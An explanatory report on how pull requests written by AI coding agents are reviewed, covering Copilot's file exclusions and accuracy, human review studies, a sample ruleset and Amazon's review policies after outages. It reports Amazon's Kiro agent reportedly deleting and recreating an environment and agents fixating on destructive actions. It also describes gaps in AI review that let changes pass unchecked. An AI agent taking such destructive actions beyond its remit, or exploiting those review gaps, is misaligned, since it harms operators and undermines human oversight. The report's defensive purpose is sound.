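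Since August 2026, Copilot code review has given pull requests from Copilot's own coding agent a full review instead of a limited one, according to GitHub (2026). When a person asks the agent for a pull request, GitHub requires "someone else" to approve it, and it isn't clear whether the AI reviewer qualifies. If it does, one company's software could both write and approve a change.

### Files that AI reviewers skip

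Copilot doesn't review every file in a pull request. As of October 2026, GitHub's documentation still lists log files, SVG images and dependency management files such as package.json and Gemfile.lock as excluded. *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review* has a longer list, which adds package-lock.json, yarn.lock, requirements.txt, go.sum and build.gradle. That list gives only examples and omits package.json, so a team should test whether Copilot reviews the files the team uses.

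When an agent adds a package for the thirty-day session, Copilot can read the code that uses the package, but it skips the manifest line and the lockfile entries that install it. It could assess the pull request as ready to approve without seeing that a transitive package has an install script, so its approval should never count toward a rule on new packages. The shop still needs its automated dependency checks and a dependency reviewer.

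The list also excludes folders named "vendor", where some projects keep copies of other people's code. An agent that copies a package there adds a dependency without changing the manifest. The shop can cover this by requiring the dependency team's approval for changes to the vendor folder.

The excluded settings files also include jest.config.js, which can set the minimum share of code that a JavaScript project's tests must cover, so Copilot might not notice if an agent lowered that minimum. SVG images can contain scripts, so an image folder is a poor choice for AI approval.

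Administrators can exclude more files through their organisation's content exclusion settings, and GitHub confirms that Copilot won't review those files. If the shop has excluded its payment code for confidentiality, Copilot's assessment won't cover that code.

Other products also skip files. CodeRabbit recommends filtering out lockfiles, binaries and generated code. Bito excludes all .json, .xml, .yml and .md files by default, according to *Excluding files, folders, or branches with filters*. This includes package.json, many CI workflows, and help pages written in Markdown. Before counting any AI approval, a team should compare the reviewer's exclusions with the paths it is allowed to approve.

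### How accurate are AI reviewers?

GitHub warns that Copilot can miss problems and make mistakes, and advises adding a human review. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested Copilot on labelled samples of vulnerable code from open-source projects in several programming languages.

That 2025 test doesn't establish how accurate the current product is, because GitHub rebuilt the reviewer in March 2026 so that it can use tools and examine the wider repository. GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) promises better findings and less noise, but GitHub sells the product. The test also used vulnerable code, so it can measure how many faults a reviewer misses but not how often it objects to sound code.

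The shop can test the current version of Copilot on its own pull requests, because Copilot gives an assessment even when approvals are off. Suppose the shop records Copilot's assessments of 500 pull requests that people review and merge as usual, and Copilot assesses 430 of them as ready to approve. The shop later finds faults in 20 of the 500, including 12 that Copilot had assessed as ready.

Copilot would have approved 60% of the faulty pull requests. Only 2.8% of the pull requests it would have approved were faulty, but that figure is low largely because only 4% of all the pull requests were faulty. The shop should therefore look at the share of faulty changes that Copilot would have approved, not just the share of its approvals that were faulty. Copilot also held back 70 pull requests, of which 62 had no known fault.

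The shop won't have found every fault yet, so it should also plant known faults in test pull requests. It should run each test several times, since a model's answers can vary.

The shop needs separate figures for each path where it might allow AI approval. A short run without faults is weak evidence. If Copilot approves 100 changes to help pages and none turns out to be faulty, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

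### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer is less useful if it tends to miss the kinds of fault that the coding agent makes. As a made-up example, suppose it catches 80% of faults in general, so that 20 out of 100 faulty pull requests get past it. If it catches only 30% of the faults in half of this agent's faulty pull requests, and still 80% in the rest, 45 get past it. A reviewer's average accuracy can therefore overstate its value for a particular agent's code.

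One possible cause is that the author and the reviewer use the same or related models. GitHub uses a mix of models for Copilot's reviews and doesn't let customers switch them. A team that wants a reviewer built on a different company's models may need a different product.

Using a different model for the review won't help if the reviewer and the coding agent rely on the same wrong information. For example, AGENTS.md can guide both the coding agent and Copilot's reviewer. If the file includes a false statement that another service ends old sessions after a password change, the agent may write code that leaves those sessions active, and the reviewer may accept it.

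A team can test whether related models share mistakes by collecting faulty pull requests from two companies' agents and having both companies' AI reviewers examine them all. Suppose reviewer A catches 50% of the faults from agent A and 70% of those from agent B, while reviewer B catches 65% and 50%. Each reviewer does worse on the work of its own company's agent, which suggests that models from the same company share mistakes. Testing only reviewer A wouldn't be enough, because agent A's faults might be harder to find.

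Corrections can make the author and reviewer less separate. For example, a developer can ask Copilot's agent to fix a problem that Copilot's reviewer found, and the reviewer may then assess the fix. For important code, a person should read the correction as well as the original change.

### Should an AI approval count?

Letting Copilot approve low-risk changes would give people more time to review the rest. If 30 of the shop's 200 monthly agent pull requests changed only help pages, and each took ten minutes to review, reviewers would save five hours a month. That is modest, but worthwhile if they spend the time on sign-in code. Mistakes on help pages are usually easy to correct, so the shop could tolerate a reviewer that misses some.

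However, this doesn't prevent one person from acting alone. An intruder who controls a developer's account could ask an agent for a change and merge it once Copilot approves. Letting Copilot approve changes to only a few paths reduces the damage but doesn't involve a second person. Copilot also can't be held responsible for a bad decision, so the shop has to name someone who is responsible for the paths Copilot may approve.

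Some organisations use AI review only in addition to human review. Britain's Ministry of Justice says in its guidance that Copilot's reviews don't replace human reviews, security reviews or testing, and that pull requests must still go through the existing approval process. Open edX, an open-source project for online courses, makes people responsible for all merged code and asks them to look for security flaws in Copilot's suggestions, especially in authentication.

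This approach can catch more mistakes while keeping the second person and the record of who approved the change. Its main drawback is its effect on reviewers' attention. Copilot may repeat comments that people have already dismissed, and a colleague who sees a favorable Copilot review may read the change less carefully. In 2025 GitHub suggested that developers run the AI review in their own editors before pushing, to fix obvious problems before a colleague looks at the code.

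A stricter policy requires human approval for every change. SLSA's two-party review needs two humans, so a branch no longer meets the rule if Copilot supplies the second agreement on even one help page. In the same 2025 advice, GitHub said that developers would always control merging. That can remain true under the preview because approving and merging are separate steps, but the person who merges may not have read the diff.

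Requiring human approval for everything is the only one of these policies that reliably involves a second person in every change, though people may stop reading if they approve dozens of trivial changes a day. The evidence on AI reviewers isn't strong enough to give up that second person for code that runs in production.

The shop should therefore use Copilot as an additional reviewer for all code and count its approval only for help pages. If the shop wants to claim two-party review for its main branch, it should move the help pages to a separate repository, where AI approvals won't affect the claim.

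### Limiting AI approval to help pages

Suppose the shop makes no such claim and keeps its help pages in the main repository, under "docs/help". The organisation's owners turn on Copilot's approvals for that repository alone, and the repository's administrator limits them to that folder. In the branch ruleset, the administrator selects "Automatically request Copilot code review" and "Review new pushes" to have Copilot review each new version.

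The shop shouldn't rely on the path setting alone while it is in preview. It can add this entry to the required reviewers in its existing ruleset, where team 103 is an all-human team of developers:

```json
{
  "reviewer": { "id": 103, "type": "Team" },
  "minimum_approvals": 1,
  "file_patterns": [
    "**/*",
    "**/.*",
    ".github/**/*",
    "!docs/help/**/*.md",
    "**/AGENTS.md",
    "**/CLAUDE.md",
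    "**/GEMINI.md",
    "**/REVIEW.md",
    "**/SKILL.md"
  ]
}
```

The first pattern covers ordinary files. The next two cover names that begin with a full stop, which an asterisk may not match. The fourth exempts Markdown files in the help folder, and the remaining patterns remove that exemption for any agent instructions stored there. The general requirement stays at one approval, which Copilot can supply for a help page. Every other change needs a developer's approval, even if Copilot approves it.

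If agents open pull requests through their own apps, the entry should require two approvals, since the initiator may belong to the team. The team should also include the security engineers, or sign-in changes will need an extra approver. It should exclude the dependency reviewers so that a new package still needs approval from two different people.

The administrator can check the configuration with harmless pull requests:

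| Test | Expected result after Copilot approves |
|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on a help page | The pull request can merge |
| Change a help page and a button colour together | It waits for a developer |
| Add an AGENTS.md file to the help folder | It waits for a developer |
| Change the manifest | It waits for a developer and a dependency reviewer |
| Push another commit to the approved help page | It waits for a new approval |

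Even a help page can do harm if it sends customers to the wrong website, so the shop should add a status check that rejects links to sites outside an approved list. Each month, the person responsible for the help pages should also read a random sample of the changes Copilot approved. If the sample contains a serious mistake, an administrator can turn off Copilot's approvals in the repository's settings, and help pages will need a colleague's approval again.

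## Do more human reviewers catch more faults?

The online shop's ruleset requires two security engineers to approve any change to its sign-in code. The second engineer keeps the first from acting alone even if she finds nothing. Whether she also catches faults he missed depends on what each of them looks for and whether she reads the change herself.

### What reviewers overlook until someone mentions security

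Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software professionals, to review a Java change of about 140 lines. The change, to a system for managing employees' holidays, failed to check what users typed in. Each participant got one of two versions at random. In one, the diff showed user input going straight into a database query, the standard pattern for SQL injection. In the other, the code accepted a negative number that would benefit the user.

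Participants didn't know the study was about security. The SQL injection was found by 52 of the 80 people who got it (65%), but the negative number by only 14 of 66 (21%). Many reviewers seem to recognise an attack they have seen in a textbook but miss one they would have to work out. A missing permission check in an agent's pull request is closer to the second kind, because the diff contains no suspicious line.

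The researchers then warned everyone that the code had a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again. This time 13 more people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the negative number, but 60 of the 146 never found the flaw. No group took a second look without a warning, so rereading may explain some of the 20 additional discoveries. But the code also contained an ordinary bug, and nobody reported it for the first time on the second look, which suggests that rereading alone helped little.

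A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), did have a comparison group. It randomly divided 150 people into four groups, who all reviewed the same 160-line change to a sign-up feature. The code wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log. It also hashed passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak hashing |
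|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, plus a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, plus a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the instruction very probably caused the improvement. They report that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds (people who found it divided by people who didn't). The percentage of reviewers who found the flaw rose about threefold for the weak hashing and fifteenfold for the log, and the second figure depends on a single person in the first group.

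These were short reviews of unfamiliar code, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment never finished it, so the rates may not hold inside a company. But more than half of the people who knew to look for security problems missed a password in a log file.

People in the first group most often said that they had concentrated on other things, had overlooked the code or didn't know enough. Three said that finding the weak hashing wasn't their job, and one of them assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". A web developer at the shop could easily think the same when he sees the security team on the list of reviewers.

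### Reviewers and vulnerabilities in real projects

In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (2014), Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues started from the open-source saying that "many eyes make all bugs shallow" and studied reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), they found that files with vulnerabilities tended to have more reviewers than other files, and that those reviewers had less security experience.

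Complicated files probably attract more reviewers and also contain more flaws, so the correlation doesn't show that extra reviewers cause vulnerabilities. A developer who is worried about a change may also invite more colleagues to look at it, or each reviewer may have relied on the others. The correlation can't separate these explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that having many reviewers makes a file safe.

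Research on a wider range of projects has found similar results. *SeRe* (2026), a paper about a collection of security-related reviews, describes Thompson and Wagner's study of 3,126 open-source projects. Projects with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers made little difference.

Having at least one reviewer seems to matter. The literature review reports that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones, and that changes with more participation in review had fewer faults after release. The second finding conflicts with the Chromium result. All these findings are correlations, and teams may skip review when they are in a hurry and more likely to make mistakes anyway.

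*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examines reviews in Chromium OS, a related operating system, and compares those that caught a vulnerability with those that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss a vulnerability if the change touched more files or directories. To the researchers' surprise, people with more reviewing experience were also more likely to miss one, perhaps because the project sent them its hardest changes. Reviewing experience also differs from the security experience that Meneely and colleagues measured, so the finding doesn't justify giving the shop's sign-in code to novices.

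Chromium's reviewers also seem to have looked mostly for things other than security. *SeRe* cites a finding that only about 1% of the project's review comments dealt with security. That fits the experiments, in which people who weren't told to look for security problems mostly looked for other things.

### A simple model of two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each have a 0.4 probability of finding a certain fault, and neither influences the other. Both miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so at least one finds it with probability 0.64.

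Now suppose that half the time the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and approves without reading the code properly. She then adds a catch only if the first reviewer misses the fault (0.6), she reads the code herself (0.5) and she spots the fault (0.4). The probability of all three is 0.12, so the pair's chance of catching the fault drops to 0.52. The table extends both cases to more reviewers.

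| Reviewers | Everyone reviews independently | Each later reviewer defers half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

Four people who often defer do barely better than two who don't. The 0.4 and the rate of deference are invented, but the 2022 experiment gives real probabilities for people who worked separately. Two uninstructed reviewers would together find the weak hashing about 38% of the time, and it would take four to match one reviewer with a security instruction. For the password in the log, it would take about twenty, although that estimate is based on only one uninstructed person finding it.

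The model overestimates how many faults multiple reviewers find, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose that half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and that a reviewer has a 0.7 chance of finding each easy fault and a 0.1 chance of finding each hard one. The average is still 0.4, but two reviewers working separately find 0.91 of the easy faults and 0.19 of the hard ones. That averages 0.55 instead of 0.64, because the second reviewer mostly finds easy faults that the first already found.

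Reviews are therefore more independent when the reviewers know different things and work separately. For the thirty-day session, one security engineer could examine how the server issues and cancels tokens while the other considers what a thief with a stolen laptop could do. Both should read the diff before they read each other's comments or the agent's summary, since a mistake in the summary could mislead them in the same way. The shop should request both reviews at once and tell each engineer that nobody else will do their checking for them. Someone who helped the agent write the change is a poor choice of reviewer because they may share the agent's assumptions.

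The shop can measure how much a second specialist adds by having two specialists separately review 100 past changes, each with a known fault. If each finds 40 faults and their finds are unrelated, about 16 should overlap, for a total of 64 different faults. If 30 overlap, they have found only 50 different faults, and the shop might do better to pair one of them with someone from another background.

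### How people review agents' code

Reviewers say that they are stricter with code from agents. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, reported a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who answered the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI systems. About 65% had less initial trust in the AI-authored ones. The respondents also described different grounds for approval:

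| What respondents reported | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reasoning through critical cases is what convinces them to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour are what convinces them | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They block the merge if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership makes them pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

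These are sensible habits, since an agent that misunderstands a task can write a test with the same misunderstanding. But the respondents were describing their own behaviour, and a survey that compares the two kinds of pull request may encourage people to report a difference. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no detectable effect on their decisions, while greater complexity made them accept more incorrect revisions. People may believe they are stricter with AI code without judging it differently.

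*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that, in the open-source projects it covers, 79.0% of merged pull requests that a person made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the project's code got faster approval and less scrutiny for AI-assisted work than core members did. Colleagues may have read some changes without leaving a record, so 79% is an upper limit on the share that nobody else read. Soualhi and Suleiman found that about half of agent changes to application and deployment code merged without outside review, which suggests that the rate varies a good deal between samples.

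*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in review rates between AI and other code across 224 organisations. A pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review. AI pull requests were typically reviewed less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors probably account for it.

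Human comments per thousand lines also fell for every kind of pull request in that study, including those without detectable AI use. The researchers interpret this as a sign of reduced attention. Some of the "non-AI" code may have come from agents that left no trace, but the fall may also mean that the volume of agent code leaves reviewers less time for all pull requests, including those written by people.

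### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence of this comes from one business software company, whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026.

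Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of that came from AI. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that adopting and using AI multiplied output by about 1.46. They are more confident that AI raised output than in the size of the increase, because developers chose when to start using it.

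The company's total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

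The percentages understate how much unexamined code the company took on. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the later percentages apply to that higher volume, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, and the number without a written human comment rose from 61 to about 245. Reviewers commented on more pull requests (about 65, up from 39), but they couldn't keep up with the growth.

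Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer may read the code carefully and find nothing, so a silent approval doesn't prove carelessness. The fall in human review was not entirely due to overload, because late in the period the company deliberately began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

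Reviewers gave agent code at least as much attention as other code. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those with an AI label were just as likely to get a human review as those without. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests had the label, so extra care for agents' code meant extra care for almost everything. A company in that position needs to decide which changes get its reviewers' time on some basis other than whether an agent wrote them.

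### What stable merge and revert rates can show

The share of pull requests the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Pull request authors didn't open a bug fix unusually often in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. The researchers conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but point out that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

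That conclusion is reasonable for faults that people notice quickly. If an agent breaks an online shop's checkout, customers complain and somebody reverts the change the same day. But code with a security flaw, such as a missing permission check, can work perfectly for every honest customer. Nobody reverts it until an attacker, a tester or a colleague discovers the flaw, which may take years.

The merge rate shows even less, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If they start approving code without reading it, the merge rate can stay high while the code gets worse.

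Reverts are also too common for a change in security to affect their rate much. Suppose the shop merges 1,000 pull requests and reverts 20. Ten of the 1,000 contain a security flaw, and someone notices and reverts one of those ten. If the number of flawed pull requests doubles, the shop reverts 21 instead of 20. Twice as many flaws reach customers, but the revert rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%, which nobody would notice.

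Studies that trace bugs back to the change that introduced them have a similar limit. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number by people in popular Python projects. The agents' code was about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. This is good evidence against the claim that merged agent code is much buggier in general. But the researchers collected their data in November 2025, when much of the agent code was only months old, and they didn't measure security flaws separately. The sample also contains only code that maintainers chose to merge.

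The shop would learn more by counting security flaws by the date the faulty code merged, no matter who finds them or when. Recent months will always look better than they are, because people have had less time to find the flaws. To test its human reviewers, the shop can also plant faults in pull requests that can't merge, as it does with Copilot.

### What specialist review costs

Suppose a larger company's agents open 200 pull requests a week, and its escalation triggers send 12% of them, or 24, to specialists. If two specialists each spend 30 minutes on every escalated pull request, the reviews take 24 hours a week in total. If each specialist can set aside six hours a week for reviews, the company needs four specialists.

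The other 176 pull requests still need a colleague's approval. At ten minutes each, as in GitHub's checklist for reviewers, they take another 29 hours.

The total hours specialists need change in proportion to each number in the calculation. If the company's output doubles, as output did in the study by He and colleagues, specialists need 48 hours. At the present volume, widening the triggers to cover 20% of pull requests raises the total to 40 hours, and narrowing them to 9% lowers it to 18.

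If the team has only 20 hours a week, it can finish 20 of the 24 pull requests that arrive. After ten weeks, 40 will be waiting, and developers will be asking for exceptions. Spending 25 minutes on each review instead of 30 would stop the queue from growing but wouldn't shorten it. To clear it, the specialists would have to review even faster, and the ruleset would still accept their approvals.

In the model, a second specialist finds fewer additional faults per hour than the first. Suppose that one in twenty of the escalated pull requests has a serious fault, or 1.2 a week, and each specialist finds a fault with probability 0.4. The first specialist spends 12 hours a week and finds an average of 0.48 faults, or one for every 25 hours. The second also spends 12 hours and, if she works independently, finds another 0.29, or one for every 42 hours. The extra time is worth spending on sign-in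 code, where the company also wants protection against a single compromised account. For a settings file that rarely contains anything serious, one specialist may be enough.

### Fatigue and routine approval

People who review all day probably miss more faults, but the direct evidence is weaker than one might expect. The literature review reports that changes reviewed by people with longer queues were more likely to contain bugs. In the 2022 experiment, people who reported longer interruptions were less likely to find the password in the log, and those who spent longer on the review were more likely to find it. Neither factor was clearly linked to finding the weak hashing. The researchers didn't assign interruptions or review times, so these factors may not have caused the differences. Each person also reviewed only one change, so the experiment didn't test whether people miss more after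 many reviews in a day.

Still, it takes little effort to reserve uninterrupted time for specialist reviews and limit how many one person does in a day. The company can set its own limit by checking whether reviewers find fewer planted faults late in a long session.

Routine approval is harder to prevent, because a tired reviewer and a careful one click the same button. The company could require specialists to write a sentence about what they checked, such as "I confirmed that a password change ends old sessions." The evidence for this is indirect. Thompson and Wagner linked thorough reviews to fewer vulnerabilities, and respondents in the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they relied on reasoning through critical cases, which such a sentence would record. No experiment here tested the requirement, and reviewers could start pasting the same sentence every time. An explicit list of changes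 that can merge without human review is better than requiring an approval that everyone gives routinely. He and colleagues recommend deciding on these changes in advance, and setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output.

### Smaller changes

The evidence for keeping changes small is stronger. In Chromium OS, reviewers caught fewer vulnerabilities in changes that spanned more files. The literature review reports that patches with more changed lines were more likely to contain a vulnerability. Both findings are correlations, and large changes often involve harder work. The experiment with 385 developers adds causal evidence, because the researchers varied the complexity and developers accepted more incorrect revisions when it was higher. But complexity isn't quite the same as size, and participants judged single revisions, not whole pull requests.

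At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled pull requests had a median of 66 changed lines after the mandate, compared with 41 for the others. Agents can easily split their work, so the initiator should ask for one purpose per pull request. For example, the thirty-day session shouldn't be in the same pull request as a redesign of the account page.

A change can be split into too many pull requests. Suppose one pull request adds a web address for exporting orders and another adds the permission check. Each may look fine by itself, but customers' orders are exposed if the first merges alone, so the address and its check belong in the same pull request. More pull requests also mean more approvals, so the company should compare total review time before and after it introduces a size limit.

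### Checklists and instructions

In the 2022 experiment, reviewers given a checklist did not do detectably better than those simply told to look for security problems, even with a seven-item list that pointed to the kinds of flaw in the code. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and 32 of the 76 people who had a checklist said it helped. Several people who had a checklist but missed the weak hashing said they hadn't known MD5 was unsafe. A checklist can remind reviewers to examine the hashing method, but they may still approve an unsafe one if they don't know which methods are safe. The two security engineers who tried the exercise beforehand found both flaws, as one would expect if knowledge matters, though two people are too few to prove much.

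The company should therefore start with a plain instruction and add a very short checklist only if its own tests show it helps. When a trigger calls in the security team, the same program can post a comment such as "Please review this change for security problems. It alters how long a customer stays signed in." The first sentence of that comment follows the experiment, while the second is based on a judgement that reviewers will do better if they know why they are needed.

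The instruction should appear only on the changes that need it. Participants in the experiment saw it once, and it may have much less effect on a reviewer who has already read it on fifty harmless pull requests.

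## What have companies and AI labs required in practice?

According to press reports, Amazon tightened its review rules after incidents in December 2025 and March 2026 that involved AI tools. The company confirms one new rule and says another never existed. Much of the reporting relies on internal documents that journalists saw and other outlets then summarised.

### The December interruption at AWS

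In December 2025, a disruption in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that the disruption had lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Reuters' summary of the report says Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's unnamed sources also described a second December outage involving Amazon's AI tools. Techzine, a technology news site, says that outage involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant.

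Amazon published a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that no customers had contacted it about the disruption and that the second outage never happened.

The two accounts of the first outage can both be true. Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro made the changes, and a report of what Kiro did doesn't explain why it had permission to do it. If both are true, an agent took a destructive action that correct permissions would have prevented.

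Amazon added several safeguards afterwards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". In its statement, Amazon didn't explain whether a colleague has to approve each command, each session or only the original grant of access. It also didn't say whether software blocks anyone who skips the review.

A branch ruleset doesn't prevent this kind of accident, because an agent with access to running systems can change them without merging anything. Even if the online shop requires two security engineers to approve changes to its sign-in files, an agent with the database password could delete the customer records without any approval. The shop should therefore keep production credentials away from its coding agents, so their work can reach customers only through the protected branch.

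### The March outages and the reported sign-off rule

The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* reports that shoppers on Amazon's retail website saw incorrect delivery times on 2 March 2026. On 5 March, an outage of about six hours kept customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. According to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*, more than 22,000 users reported problems with the site that month to the tracking service Downdetector. Amazon said at the time that a software deployment had caused the outage.

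On 10 March, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, discussed the failures at a weekly operations meeting. The Financial Times reported that a briefing for the meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the newspaper had seen two versions of the briefing and that the later one did not mention AI. Someone may have removed the reference because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

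The most widely repeated part of the story was a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as settled, adding that Amazon had always reviewed code but had never before required a separate approval for AI output.

Amazon told Fortune that it has no such requirement. In a public statement, it also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. According to the statement, only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its original assertions, but the statement doesn't list them.

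The report of a sign-off rule is therefore unconfirmed, and Amazon has flatly denied it. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, but that is only a guess.

None of these accounts describes software that would have enforced the rule, and such software would have been hard to write. A program can look up an engineer's grade, but it can't reliably tell whether AI helped with a change. In the wiki incident, the engineer took advice from an AI tool. If the resulting change contained no AI-written code, the diff would not have shown that the tool was involved. The rule would have depended on engineers declaring their use of AI.

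The reported rule also relied on seniority instead of knowledge of the affected system. A senior engineer who trusted the same outdated wiki page could have approved the same mistake. Because the rule covered only junior and mid-level staff, a risky change written by a senior engineer's agent could have received only ordinary review.

### A 90-day reset for critical systems

Business Insider, also citing internal documents, reported a different measure at Amazon, a 90-day "code safety reset". It covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers' shopping and include ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. According to NDTV's account of the report, engineers working on these systems had to get two reviewers, document their changes and use an internal approval tool, and automated rules also applied. Treadwell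 described the measures as temporary "controlled friction". He promised more durable safeguards, some "deterministic" (fixed rules that give the same result every time) and some run by AI agents.

The reset and Amazon's denial can both be true. The denial is about approvals for engineers who use AI tools, while the reset, as reported, depended on which system a change affected. An engineer who edited the payment system by hand would have needed two reviewers, but one who had an agent edit a minor internal tool might have needed no extra approval. Amazon didn't mention the reset in its statement, so this interpretation is inferred from the wording.

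If the reports are accurate, the reset had a better trigger than the sign-off rule, because a program can check whether a change belongs to one of 335 listed systems, just as the shop's ruleset checks for sign-in files. That check doesn't depend on anyone admitting to using AI. The approval tool and automated rules suggest that software did at least part of the enforcement, but the reports don't establish whether it blocked a deployment that lacked a second reviewer.

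If the reset began on 10 March, it ended around 8 June. Amazon's statements contain no figures on whether it worked. A drop in outages would be weak evidence that it did, because the company acted after an unusually bad period and the following months would probably have looked better even without any new rule. Comparing the 335 systems with similar ones outside the reset over the same three months would be more informative, as would counting the faults that only the second reviewer caught.

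### The case against repeated approval

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, an engineer and vice president at Amazon Security, told the technology news site The Register that human approval is a weak control when people have to give it repeatedly. Someone who approves an agent's actions "time after time" will at first do a good job, he said, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes the interview at length.

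He bases this on the normalisation of deviance, a concept he had applied to security in a 2017 talk. People skip a step in a procedure, nothing bad happens, and skipping it becomes normal. His example is a hospital emergency room, where a new staff member runs to every alarm and, after enough false ones, stops responding. Approving agents' actions may be worse in that, as Hembree points out, the consequences of a bad approval often arrive much later, so the reviewer gets little feedback.

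The argument is plausible, but the quotations contain no measurements of Amazon's own reviewers. They also concern an agent's individual actions, such as running a command, which people approve far more often than pull requests. Suppose a developer runs 12 sessions in a day, and each produces one pull request and requires her approval for 30 commands. She makes 360 decisions, mostly about harmless commands, while her colleagues review 12 pull requests. Twelve careful reviews are still a lot of work, but each reviewer sees a finished change and can judge it as a whole.

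Amazon also has a commercial reason to favour fewer approvals. Hembree notes that AWS sells the infrastructure customers use to run agents, and customers can run many more agents if nobody has to approve each step.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which a named person remains responsible for everything an agent does. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs distinguish what Brandwine's agent did on his behalf from what he did himself. If his agent writes a script that causes an outage, he considers that his responsibility. Automated limits and narrow permissions restrict what the agent can do.

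This gives investigators a clear record, but it involves only one person. An intruder who controlled Brandwine's account could direct his agents, and the logs would show Brandwine's name. The named person may also not have had a fair chance to prevent the failure. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter that often criticises Amazon, accuses the company's leaders of blaming their engineers for the outages to protect the reputation of its AI tools.

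Brandwine also described agents that fixate on one destructive approach, such as deleting and recreating a database they were asked to upgrade. The Financial Times described Kiro's behaviour in December similarly. Brandwine said that explaining in the agent's instructions why an action would cause an outage worked much better than simply forbidding it.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises the company's response to a US government request for advice, calls for fixed limits outside the model on which tools an agent can use and what data it can reach. Instructions alone are not enough because manipulated input can override a prompt. A team can use both written instructions and fixed limits, such as a ruleset.

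### Fewer approvals, and a second reviewer where it counts

In the same document, AWS says a person should still make the final decision before an agent changes valuable production data, starts a financial transaction or sends sensitive information outside the company. It warns that approval of routine actions becomes a reflex and shifts the blame to people "placed in a position to fail".

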